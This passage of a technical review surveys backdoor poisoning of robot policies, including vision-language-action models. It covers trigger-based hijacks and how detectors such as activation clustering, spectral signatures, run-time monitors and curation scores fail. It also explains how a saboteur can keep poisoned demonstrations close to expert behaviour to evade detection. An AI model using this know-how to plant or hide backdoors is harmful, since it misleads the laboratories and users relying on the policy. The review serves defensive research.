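Other backdoors do change the actions, but the new actions can be ordinary too. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In the paper's own attack, a code word and an object together make the robot carry out a different task. In simulation, that task's movements came from the same benchmark as the honest demonstrations. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang,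 Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor made an arm drop a screw while lifting it, a movement within the limits the arm's controller enforces.

| Study | Poisoned share | Policy | Result when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 0.9% of demonstrations | Real arm | Never completes its task |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 1% of demonstrations | Simulated arm | Completes the attacker's task in 86.4% of runs |
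| Kalra and colleagues | 2.31% of state-action pairs | Racing game | Takes the attacker's action about 96% of the time |
| Li and colleagues | 4% of demonstrations | Simulated arm, three models | Completes the attacker's task in 58.4% of runs on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% of demonstrations (5 recordings) | Two industrial arms | Attack works in 8 to 10 of 10 runs |

The 86.4% in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* applies to an attacker who also controls the training. A laboratory that trains its own policy on pooled recordings faces a weaker attack. With ordinary training on 1% poisoned data, the better of two earlier attacks completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of runs, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. Making the robot fail its real task was much easier, and one of the two attacks did so in about 80% of triggered runs.

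### Activation clustering

If a policy has learned to respond to a trigger, its network must compute something different when the trigger is present. Two methods from image classification look for this difference in the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute for each input.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its features, but it may call a stop sign a speed limit because of a sticker. Their method has five steps:

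1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by class and compress the activations to about ten numbers each.
4. Split each class in two with k-means, which assigns each example to the group with the nearest average.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even when a class has no poison. The simplest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, though some split 70/30. In poisoned classes, the smaller group's share of the class was usually close to the share that was poisoned. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, was usually higher for poisoned classes, but its ranges for clean and poisoned classes overlapped.

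Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new network without the suspect group and then using it to classify that group. If the new network mostly assigns the given labels, the group is probably clean. If it mostly assigns another class, the group is probably poisoned. This check would work poorly against the sticker in the brick example, because training a policy without those 20 recordings would give no basis for judging their left turns wrong.

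On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method reached an F1 score of almost 100%, compared with 15.8% for the same clustering on raw pixels. Training had made the trigger stand out, whereas a likelihood score becomes less useful as the policy learns the backdoor.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train on the suspect data and treat each class separately, but they give every example a score instead of assigning it to a group. With R(xᵢ) for the activations of example i and R̄ for the class average,

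τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here v is the top singular vector of the centred activations, the direction in which they vary most. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples in each class, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch.

The method works if the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share δ of a class is poisoned, and the average activations of the poisoned and honest examples are a distance g apart. This gap adds δ(1 − δ)g² to the variance along the line between the averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poison if

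g² ≥ 6σ²/δ,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group, in any direction. At δ = 10%, the gap has to be at least 7.7σ, and at 1% it has to be 24.5σ. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so a smaller gap may be enough in practice, but the gap still has to grow as the poison gets rarer.

The main tests added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In 9 of 16 tests, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, it missed 57 of 250. That backdoor had worked only 74% of the time before the removal, and it worked 2% of the time after retraining, so the remaining poisoned images did little harm. Leaving 57 poisoned demonstrations in a dataset could still matter a great deal when a laboratory chooses its cut-off.

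The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so has to clean all of them. With ten classes and an allowance of 250 poisoned images in each, the method removes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned, a precision of no more than 6.7%. This loss is acceptable for small photographs, but discarding 7.5% of a set of robot recordings would be more harmful.

### When honest variation is larger

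A small example shows how both methods can fail. Describe each of ten recordings by two activations. Eight honest recordings lie at (−s, 0) or (s, 0), four at each point, because the operators use two styles. Two poisoned recordings lie at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1), and the results depend on how far apart the honest styles are:

| | Styles close together (s = 1) | Styles far apart (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
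| Sum of squares, first activation | 8 | 128 |
| Sum of squares, second activation | 40 | 40 |
| Direction of v | Second activation | First activation |
| Score of each honest recording | 1 | 16 |
| Score of each poisoned recording | 16 | 0 |
| Removed (top three) | Both poisoned, one honest | Three honest |

K-means makes the same mistake. It separates the two poisoned recordings from the rest when s = 1, but when s = 4 it separates the two honest styles from each other and groups the poisoned recordings with one of them.

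In this arrangement, both methods find the poison only if its distance from the midpoint between the honest styles exceeds s/√δ, where δ is the contamination rate. This threshold is 2.2 times s at a contamination rate of 20% and 7.1 times s at 2%.

Classes that mix several kinds of example could cause this problem too. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues by merging cats and dogs into "pets". Detection still worked almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that training doesn't push a network to separate 7s from 8s when both have the same label, so variation among the clean examples in the class stays small.

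A robot policy doesn't have that advantage. It has to turn the arm left in one recording and right in another, so its last layer must keep the two apart. Its actions are also usually continuous, so there are no classes to sort by. OpenVLA, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, divides each of the arm's seven action values into 256 bins, but treating every combination as a class would give 256⁷ classes, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Sorting by one action value at a time would give only 256 classes, but each would mix frames from reaching, carrying and placing.

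Without classes, the poison is also harder to find because it makes up a smaller share of the data being searched. In the photograph tests, 250 poisoned images were about 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. At that lower share, the gap needed in the formula above would be about three times as large.

Long recordings reduce the share of poisoned frames further. A thousand recordings of 450 frames contain 450,000 frames. If 20 of them show a trigger for ten frames each, only 0.04% of the frames are poisoned, and the distance in the two-style example would have to be 47 times s. Averaging the activations over each recording brings the contamination rate back to 2%, but ten frames out of 450 shift a recording's average by only 2% of the original gap.

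Correctly labelled poison weakens both methods even in image classification. Tran and colleagues expect a strong signal because the backdoor changes an example's label, but no label changes when the action is already correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on poisoned images that differed little from clean ones of the same class. The test was given the class to search and could flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned, but it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise warns that subtle triggers may leave activations too similar to separate.

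### The BAFFLE tests

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried both methods on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards. They poisoned 10% of the steps in datasets for three simulated robots and a simulated car. The trigger for the car was a small white patch in its images. For the robots, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values, so no reading was unusual on its own.

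These datasets contain a reward for every step, which pure demonstrations lack, and the attack gives harmful actions high rewards. Gong and colleagues trained nine kinds of agent on each dataset. The behaviour cloning agent ignores the rewards, so its results are the most relevant to demonstrations. The last two columns of the table show activation clustering's results on that agent.

| Task | Mean F1, both methods and all agents | Precision, behaviour cloning | Detection rate, behaviour cloning |
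|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.12 | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 0.07 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 0.21 | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 0.34 | 52.3% | 100% |

The average F1 for robot control was 0.14. Neither method's average precision reached 20% on any of the three robots, so typically more than four in five flagged observations were clean. Gong and colleagues suggest that detection worked better in driving because a white patch differs so much from the pixels around it.

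The averages hide large differences between agents. On the same driving dataset, activation clustering had an F1 of zero for three agents and above 0.9 for three others. One would expect this if k-means sometimes splits the data by the trigger and sometimes by an ordinary difference in driving.

The way Gong and colleagues applied the methods may explain some of the failures. They describe clustering all the observations together, without first sorting them by action, and flagging any group that held less than 35% of the total. Some of the clean digit classes split 70/30, so this rule would have flagged clean data there too. Spectral signatures had an advantage because the number of observations to remove was set at 1.2 times the true amount of poison, which a real defender would not know.

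The poisoned steps were also scattered at random, about one in ten, so almost every long trajectory would contain some. These results are from 2022 and are weak evidence about a saboteur who contributes a few complete recordings. They show that a method with nearly perfect scores on digits can fail on a policy.

If screening misses the poison, further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Gong and colleagues continued training on clean data for a tenth of the original training time, but performance with the trigger improved by no more than 8.1% on average in any task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 5,000 further steps on clean data lowered the attacker's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and also lowered success on ordinary tasks by five percentage points.

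### Watching the policy at run time

Several defences from 2026 monitor the trained policy while it runs rather than screening the training data. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how uncertain the network is about each part of the camera image at each layer. In the two attacks studied, the trigger made this uncertainty nearly uniform across the image. The defender records a few clean episodes and uses them to set a threshold for what counts as normal.

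When a frame exceeds the threshold, the method looks for a small region that gets unusually strong attention in the network's later layers. It masks candidate regions of up to about 6% of the image and checks whether the score returns to normal. If masking a region restores a normal score, the method paints over that region before the policy chooses its next action. Otherwise, the robot switches to a fail-safe.

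Against one of the two attacks, this reduced the attack's average success rate over four sets of tasks from 100% to 7.0%. Task success without the trigger changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Compressing the images or adding noise to them didn't weaken the attack at all. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that occupy a small part of the image. They don't promise recovery from a colour filter over the whole scene or a trigger designed to evade their method.

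Zhang and colleagues use a simpler approach on a real arm. They mark the parts of the image that matter for the task, use the policy's attention to find suspicious areas elsewhere, and replace those pixels. With the trigger present, the arm completed its sorting task in all five trials with this defence and in none after fine-tuning on clean data. They also report one successful attack in five trials with the defence, so either the arm recovered after dropping a screw or the two counts come from different runs. Five trials are too few to estimate how often the defence fails, and a trigger on one of the task's own objects could get past the defence.

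Other defences use variations of the same idea. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) reconstructs the camera image to erase the trigger, but tests this at a poisoning rate of 30%, far above what an attacker needs. *TMT* (2026) aims to detect backdoors in tasks the detector has not encountered. In one of its examples, an eggplant on the table makes the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. A defence that preserves everything relevant to the task might well fail to remove this trigger, because a vegetable can seem relevant to the task.

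Run-time monitoring can protect a laboratory that downloads a trained policy without seeing its training data. It can also stop a backdoor that dataset screening missed, if the trigger leaves a trace the monitor can recognise. Defences that clean only the camera image do not protect against the trigger word used by Bühler and Schutera. They also do not help against an attack that closely imitates the expert without any trigger, because there is nothing to remove.

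A run-time alarm could also make the dataset easier to screen. Once the monitor has isolated the sticker, the laboratory can search its recordings for that sticker instead of testing millions of possible cues. It can then compare the actions with and without the sticker and check whether the suspicious recordings came from the same contributor.

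## Legitimate variation that looks like an attack

Tracing a group of suspicious recordings to one contributor does not prove an attack, because honest operators have habits too. Their recordings can also look unusual because of the route they chose, where the arm started, a pause, or a mistake they corrected. Each of these affects anomaly scores differently.

### What honest variation does to a score

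Suppose one operator carries the brick 3 cm higher than everyone else for all 450 frames. Dynamic time warping adds up the gaps between matched frames, so it places this recording about 1,350 cm from a typical one. A dangerous swing that takes the arm 30 cm off course for ten frames adds only about 300 cm. The Fréchet distance uses only the largest gap, so it reverses the order, giving 3 cm for the habit and 30 cm for the swing.

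Differences between operators also make the policy harder to learn. *Learning from the Best* (2026) divides a policy's error into a part that training can reduce and a noise floor, which comes from operators taking different actions in the same state. No policy can get below that floor, so the paper argues for keeping only smooth, skilled demonstrations. This is a reason to filter honest data even when nobody suspects an attack.

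Some tasks have several good solutions. In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN* (Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2018), a robot can move a box diagonally by pushing the short side and the long side in either order. Averaging the two solutions makes the gripper push the corner, with unpredictable results. Anomaly scores depend on how many operators use each solution. If 950 recordings go left around an obstacle and 50 go right, a Mahalanobis distance based on that choice alone is 4.4 for the right-hand recordings and 0.2 for the others. A score based on the five nearest neighbours treats both groups as normal, because each recording has many similar recordings close to it.

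A rare starting position affects some scores far more than others. The Fréchet distance between two paths can't be smaller than the distance between their starting points. If an operator starts the arm 40 cm from its usual place, the recording is at least 40 cm from every ordinary one, even if the rest of the motion is normal. Dynamic time warping sums the distances between matched points, so the unusual start adds only the distances from the few moments before the arm joins the usual route.

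Pauses can make a recording look more normal. Suppose the actions in a 450-frame recording have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.22, and the operator then adds a five-second pause that the policy predicts with a probability of 0.99. The average falls to 0.17. Dynamic time warping ignores the pause if the data contains only positions, but the recording is now a third longer than usual, which affects any score based on duration.

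Recoveries raise almost every score because the arm leaves the usual route, reverses some of its movements and takes longer to finish. Sojib and colleagues, in their work on salvaging flawed demonstrations, suggest tracking the Mahalanobis distance over time, since a rising distance means the robot is drifting from normal behaviour and a falling one means it is recovering. This could help avoid flagging honest corrections, but a saboteur who does something harmful and then returns to the usual route produces the same rise and fall.

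### Why recoveries are worth keeping

A policy trained only on flawless runs has no example of what to do after a slip. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes how such policies work well from clean starting states but get worse once the robot drifts from the demonstrated states.

Rahmatizadeh and colleagues offer early evidence that flawed demonstrations can help. One user steered a virtual gripper with a mouse and keyboard, and recorded 650 demonstrations of putting a box on a shelf and 1,614 of pushing a box into position. The user sometimes missed the grasp, hit the shelf or pushed too far, then tried to correct the error but did not always succeed. The researchers trained on all the demonstrations, including the failures.

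Rahmatizadeh and colleagues then moved the policy to a physical robot, which succeeded in 80% of trials on the shelf task and 60% on the pushing task. The robot often corrected its mistakes. For example, if the gripper passed the box without touching it, the robot tried again nearer the centre. The researchers attribute these corrections to the imperfect demonstrations, but they didn't train a comparison policy without those demonstrations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

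*RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. When a partly trained policy was about to fail, operators took over, moved the robot back to a familiar state and then completed the current step. Policies trained on this data did better than policies trained on interventions that mostly just pushed the task forward. The robot learned to hang up a shirt with 78.3% success from 5 hours of data, while an earlier system needed about 89 hours to reach 75% on a similar task. However, these recoveries responded to the policy's own mistakes, so the accidental recoveries in a pooled dataset may be less useful.

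Recoveries are also rare. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in 3.68% of the episodes. At that rate, the laboratory's 1,000 recordings would include about 37 with a recovery, nearly twice the 20 poisoned ones. A detector that flagged both groups and nothing else would have a precision of 35%, and deleting what it flagged would remove every example of a recovery.

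### DemInf: predictable actions as a sign of quality

Research on demonstration quality offers the best available test of whether unusual recordings are harmful, because it compares policies trained with and without them. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, present a method called DemInf, which ranks demonstrations by how much they contribute to the mutual information between states and actions:

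I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions across the dataset, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The mutual information is high if the robot takes many different actions but each one is predictable from the state. Without H(A), a dataset in which the robot always repeats one action would get the best possible score.

To estimate this, DemInf first compresses states and short sequences of actions with two variational autoencoders. It defines the distance between two moments as the larger of their state distance and their action distance. For each moment, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, then counts how many states (n_s) and how many actions (n_a) lie within that distance. The moment contributes, apart from constants,

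−ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A demonstration's score is the average over its moments.

With k = 5, both counts might be 5 if everyone acts alike in similar states, and the contribution is −3.4. If operators act differently there, the method has to search further to find five moments with a similar state and action, and that wider search may include 50 similar states. The contribution then falls to −5.6. A moment in an unfamiliar state can also score badly, because its nearest neighbours are far away and a distance that reaches them may include most of the actions in the dataset. Rare starting positions and recoveries can therefore lower the score just as errors do.

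Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on several datasets in which people had graded the demonstrations. One was robomimic, a benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task from operators of three skill levels. With camera images as input, training on the data filtered by DemInf raised success at moving a can by over 10% compared with training on all the data. For fitting a nut on a peg, DemInf was the only method tested that did better than training on the full dataset.

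The results on a real robot arm were less clear. Half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, such as dropped objects, long detours or jerky movements. Removing the lower-scoring half gave better policies than removing a random half. But in the pen-in-cup task, the policy trained on all the demonstrations did slightly better over 15 trials than the one trained on the filtered set. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more data, even poor data.

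The DemInf paper also acknowledges that its method can prefer predictable data that makes no progress. A robot that stays still is very predictable, so the paper recommends removing pauses first and checking that every demonstration completes the task. The method averages scores over whole demonstrations because single moments are misleading. Even in skilled demonstrations, the score was lowest while the robot grasped the object, since it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close. A saboteur might well choose to interfere during the grasp, when unpoisoned data already looks least regular.

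### A smoothness score that measures length

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a much simpler score. Inexperienced operators tend to oscillate and make abrupt corrections, which should add high frequencies to the gripper's path. The power spectral density score adds up the power at all frequencies:

W(τ) = Σ_Ω Σ_d |X_d(Ω)|²

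X_d(Ω) is the discrete Fourier transform of the gripper's position along axis d, at frequency Ω. A lower W is supposed to indicate a smoother demonstration. Scoring a dataset took about 10 seconds, compared with 300 minutes for DemInf.

Sojib and colleagues report that removing the worst-scoring half of the data raised average success from 58% to 74% in eight simulated experiments. DemInf reached 71%. Most of the gain came from demonstrations by lay users, while skilled and mixed-skill data left less room for improvement. In a second test, five older adults taught a real robot arm to open a microwave. Removing the worst 40% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%, with 20 trials per policy.

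Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, show that the score doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's identity, the total power of a signal over all frequencies can also be calculated from the signal itself:

W(τ) = T Σₜ ‖xₜ‖² = T² × (mean of ‖xₜ‖²)

Here xₜ is the gripper's position at frame t and T is the number of frames. Shuffling the frames of a smooth recording makes the motion jerky but leaves W unchanged. W is 44% higher for an 18-second recording than for a 15-second one with the same average squared position. It also depends on where the laboratory puts the origin of its coordinates.

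The score ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. On three robomimic tasks, its rank correlation with episode length was between 0.993 and 0.999. Its best 150 demonstrations of the nut task were the same 150 that a ranking by length selected.

The reported gains could still be real. Lay users' longest recordings often contain repeated failed attempts, so keeping the short ones may be a good rule for such data. But that rule would discard many recoveries, and the policies Hu and colleagues trained to recover also took longer in their successful runs.

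### The June 2026 audit

Scores like these are tested on different datasets, but *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compares seven such scores on the same data, from a simple simulation in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller supplied the clean demonstrations, and Bedi altered 40% of the dataset in one of two ways.

The first dataset contained subtle faults: shaky actions, a fast tremor, recordings cut to about half their length, and detours in which the arm retraced part of its path. In the second, the gripper opened while carrying the object and dropped it. The scorers had no access to the labels.

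Five of the seven scorers used only actions or length: smoothness, entropy (here the spread of the actions, with more spread scored as better), episode length, an isolation forest and an ensemble. The other two also used states. One measured distance to the nearest neighbours, and the other, trajectory alignment, measured agreement with the dataset's overall behaviour.

For each scorer, Bedi trained policies on 150 of the demonstrations it preferred. The table gives averages over three training runs.

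| Scorer | AUC, subtle faults | AUC, early release | Success, subtle faults | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.86 | not reported | 48.0% |
| Episode length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | 0.76 | not reported | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
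| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| No filtering | | | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Clean data only | | | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The isolation forest detected the subtle faults very well but did barely better than guessing on early release. A single wrong gripper command hardly changes the summary statistics of a recording's actions. Smoothness did worse than guessing and tended to give the recordings with the dropped object better scores than the clean ones. Only the two scorers that used the states detected early release well.

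Detection didn't guarantee a better policy. Nearest neighbours recovered 12 of the 27 percentage points lost to early release, while trajectory alignment recovered about one.

The success rates for subtle faults are too noisy to rank the scorers, varying by up to 20 points between training runs. The ensemble rated nearly every faulty demonstration above nearly every clean one, but its policy only did as well as one trained without filtering. Smoothness scores barely differed between faulty and clean demonstrations, yet the resulting policy nearly matched the one trained on clean data. Bedi therefore treats the success rates as preliminary, and also notes that early release was chosen partly because it would be hard to see in the actions.

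#### When episode length gives the answer away

In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi repeated the comparison in a more realistic simulator. At first, five scorers had an AUC of 1.00 because successful recordings ended after about 325 steps, while recordings with a dropped object ran to the limit of 500. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUC fell to 0.44 for the isolation forest and 0.71 for nearest neighbours.

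The best detector in this test had an AUC of 0.80 but led to a policy with 13.3% success, while trajectory alignment had an AUC of 0.64 and led to one with 90.0% success. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because 64 of the 80 demonstrations were defective and each filter kept 60. At least 44 of those 60 were defective, so filtering lowered the contamination rate from 80% to 73% at best. The policy's success seems to have depended on which defective demonstrations remained.

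*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) evaluates scoring each phase of the task separately, a plausible remedy because the object drops in only one phase. Separate scoring was not the best of three strategies on any of the three tasks tested. Averaging over four phases gives the phase with the defect only a quarter of the weight, so a clean demonstration with a slightly odd approach can rank below a defective one that looks ordinary until the drop. The experiment again used 80% contamination, and choosing a scorer for each phase required training and testing policies, which goes beyond unsupervised detection.

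### What happens when nothing is wrong with the data

*CuraEval* tests honest variation more directly, because every demonstration it uses is a success by a human operator. Xu and colleagues used various scores to select 25%, 50% or 75% of the 300 robomimic demonstrations for each task. They compared policies trained on these subsets with policies trained on random subsets of the same size or on the full dataset. The table gives success rates on the nut task for one type of policy.

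| Selection | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest recordings | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest power spectral density score | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Smoothest (spectral arc length) | 63.3% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Largest contribution to diversity | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Full dataset | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Some selections did better than random ones. Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for random selection, and the difference remained significant after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons. But no selection did significantly better than the full dataset after the correction. Small benefits remain possible, since one variant of the spectral score, calculated from velocities, reached 82.4% with 75% of the data, and its 95% interval ran from 0.9 points below the full dataset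 to 6.4 points above it.

The diversity row comes closest to testing whether unusual demonstrations are harmful. That selector keeps the demonstrations that add most to the variety of paths. Of the 75 it kept for the nut task, 51 came from the less skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. The policy trained on them succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 60–63% for three random selections. On the can task, the success rate was 74.0%, compared with 94.7% for random selection. These demonstrations were poor training data on their own, but there is no clear evidence that they did harm as part of the full dataset.

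Skill doesn't fully explain the result. Two other diversity selectors kept the same number of demonstrations from each skill level, but their policies succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time.

How much honest data a laboratory can discard without lowering success depends on the task. Training on only the shortest quarter of the recordings gave 97.7% success on the easy can task, compared with 96.7% for the full dataset. On the nut task, the same selection lowered success by almost 17 points.

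#### How the evaluation can create a benefit

Xu and colleagues initially found that filtering the nut demonstrations to the shortest 75% raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They had tested each policy at several points during training, with 50 trials each time, and reported the highest result. When they tested only the final version of each policy from the same training runs, with 200 trials and a different random seed, success was 80.5% with the full dataset and 79.5% with the filtered one. A second type of policy showed the same reversal.

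With 50 trials and a true success rate of 80%, one measurement has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Taking the highest of several such measurements tends to overstate the success rate, by an amount that can differ between the two datasets. Xu and colleagues changed three things at once, so their comparison can't show which one mattered most. But it does make similar gains in other studies hard to trust without a fixed rule for choosing which version of the policy to report.

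### What carries over to malicious data

The same false alarms can occur here, since a slow operator or an honest recovery can look unusual whether or not somebody has poisoned the dataset. The warning about length also applies, because a detector that appears to recognise bad behaviour may only be recognising long recordings, and a saboteur can easily make a recording of normal length.

The detection results carry over less well, because nobody designed these defects to hide and they made up 40% or 80% of the data in Bedi's tests. Early release is the closest to an attack, because it puts the same wrong action in the same part of the task. Every scorer limited to actions or length missed it in the first audit, even though the dropped object was clearly visible in the states. The isolation forest's success with shaky actions and tremor is less relevant, because an attacker has no reason to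 make the motion shaky.

Bedi recommends judging a filter by the policy it produces. That works for ordinary mistakes, but such a test can miss a triggered backdoor.

A quality filter can increase the contamination rate. Sojib and colleagues limit their spectral score to inadvertent errors and exclude coordinated efforts to fool the learner. A saboteur who works quickly would score well on it. DemInf gives higher scores to actions that are predictable from the state, so poisoned recordings may score well if the trigger always comes with the same action. If a filter discards half of the laboratory's 1,000 recordings but keeps all 20 poisoned ones, the contamination rate rises from 2% to 4%.

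## Attacks that stay close to expert behaviour

A saboteur who expects a detector can make his recordings more like the honest ones, which makes them harder to flag but also reduces the harm each one can do. If he behaved exactly like an honest operator, he would be impossible to detect and would do no damage. Short of that, the damage he can do depends on how closeness is measured. The strictest measure compares how often each possible trajectory occurs, while Alipanah's similarity bound ε compares only average features.

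### A limit on every detector

The total variation distance V is the largest gap between the probabilities that poisoned and honest sources give to the same set of trajectories:

V = max over S of |P_bad(S) − P_honest(S)|

S can be any set of trajectories, such as all those in which the gripper opens before the arm stops. V is 0 if both sources produce any given trajectory equally often, and 1 if no trajectory could come from both.

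A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of trajectories. Its detection rate D is the probability that a poisoned trajectory falls in that set, and its false alarm rate F is the probability that an honest one does. V is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set, so D − F can't exceed V for any such detector.

The same argument limits AUC, which equals the area under the curve of D against F as the threshold moves. The curve can't rise above F + V or above 1. The area under the sloping part of this ceiling is V(1 − V) + (1 − V)²/2, and the flat part adds V, so

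AUC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

The table shows what these limits allow at a false alarm rate of 5%, with precision calculated for a contamination rate δ of 2%.

| V | Highest detection rate | Highest precision | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 6% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 13% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 18% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 28% | 0.995 |

With V = 0.1, the laboratory would catch on average at most 3 of its 20 poisoned recordings and would also flag 49 honest ones. A better network or more computing power wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the recordings.

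V can be low because all 20 poisoned recordings are slightly unusual, or because 18 show honest behaviour and two are blatant attacks. In the second case, a good detector could catch the two without any false alarms, and the other 18 would do no harm.

A high V doesn't guarantee that a defender will succeed, because V describes the best detector that somebody with full knowledge of both sources could build. If a coloured sticker appears in every poisoned recording and in no honest one, V is 1, but a defender who doesn't know about the sticker may still find nothing.

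No calculation on a recording can increase V, so a score based only on motor commands can't separate the two sources better than the best score based on the full recording. A laboratory can improve its chances of detecting the poisoned trajectories by recording more, for example the gripper's force or a second camera view. This works best if the saboteur doesn't know about the extra measurement and so doesn't imitate it.

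V also limits average harm. If every trajectory earns a reward between 0 and 100, the average reward of poisoned trajectories is at most 100V below the honest average, or 10 points when V is 0.1. The pooled dataset is even closer to honest data, at a distance of δV. If V is 0.1 and δ is 2%, the share of trajectories with any given property differs from the honest share by at most 0.2 percentage points.

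These limits are not very informative about rare situations such as the tipped brick, where a few poisoned recordings can outnumber the honest ones. If the saboteur tips the brick over and does something harmful in only two of his 20 recordings, V is about 0.1. But if only one honest recording contains a tipped brick, the policy may still learn the wrong response.

### How much damage the similarity bound allows

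If μ_E is the expert's average feature totals and μ_A the attacker's, Alipanah's similarity bound is

‖μ_A − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the policy to the average features of the whole dataset, which are (1 − δ)μ_E + δμ_A. Since the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the policy loses

δ · w·(μ_E − μ_A) ≤ δ · ε · ‖w‖.

The expression on the left follows from Alipanah's proof that the attacker does the most damage by making his demonstrations earn as little reward as possible. The limit on the right follows because the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. Halving either the contamination rate or the similarity bound halves the greatest possible loss.

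The experiments used datasets of 1,000 trajectories in the two grid worlds. In CliffWorld, the reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping into the cliff and −1 for each step. In Four Rooms, it is 1 for reaching the goal, −3 for entering one hazardous square and −1 for each step. Alipanah inferred a reward from each mixed dataset, trained a new policy on it and evaluated that policy with the true reward. For comparison, other datasets contained random behaviour held to the same similarity bound.

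In CliffWorld, 10% malicious data did about as much damage as 50% random data. If the loss is proportional to δ, as in the formula, each malicious trajectory did about five times as much harm as a random one. Raising ε made malicious data steadily more harmful, while the effect of random data levelled off because random actions aren't chosen to do harm with the extra freedom. The errors in malicious trajectories also tended to occur near the cliff, although nobody had programmed this. Alipanah suggests that the learner then underestimates how dangerous those squares are.

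Performance fell less sharply in Four Rooms, though malicious data still did more harm than random data. Alipanah attributes the milder decline to the larger grid, smaller penalties and longer episodes, in which the agent has more time to recover from a mistake.

The scale of ε probably also explains some of the difference. If the features count visits to each square, two trajectories can differ by at most about 14 in CliffWorld and 71 in Four Rooms. An ε of 10 therefore allows most of the possible difference in CliffWorld but only about a seventh of it in Four Rooms.

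The loosest bounds also allow behaviour that is far from the expert's. At ε = 10, Alipanah's plots show the average return in CliffWorld falling from about 15 with expert data to about −80 with only malicious data. An agent must spend most of its ten steps in the cliff to lose that much. At ε = 0.5, a policy trained on only malicious data still achieved roughly half of the expert's return. By the formula, 10% contamination at that bound would lower the return by less than one point out of 15.

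These attack experiments did not include a detector, so they measure the damage that a given ε allows but not whether a defender would notice trajectories with that ε. They also assume that the attacker knows the environment's dynamics, the true reward weights and the expert's behaviour, which Alipanah presents as a worst case. A contributor to the brick dataset knows what counts as success but would have to guess the other operators' averages. Alipanah limits the conclusions to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in small environments.

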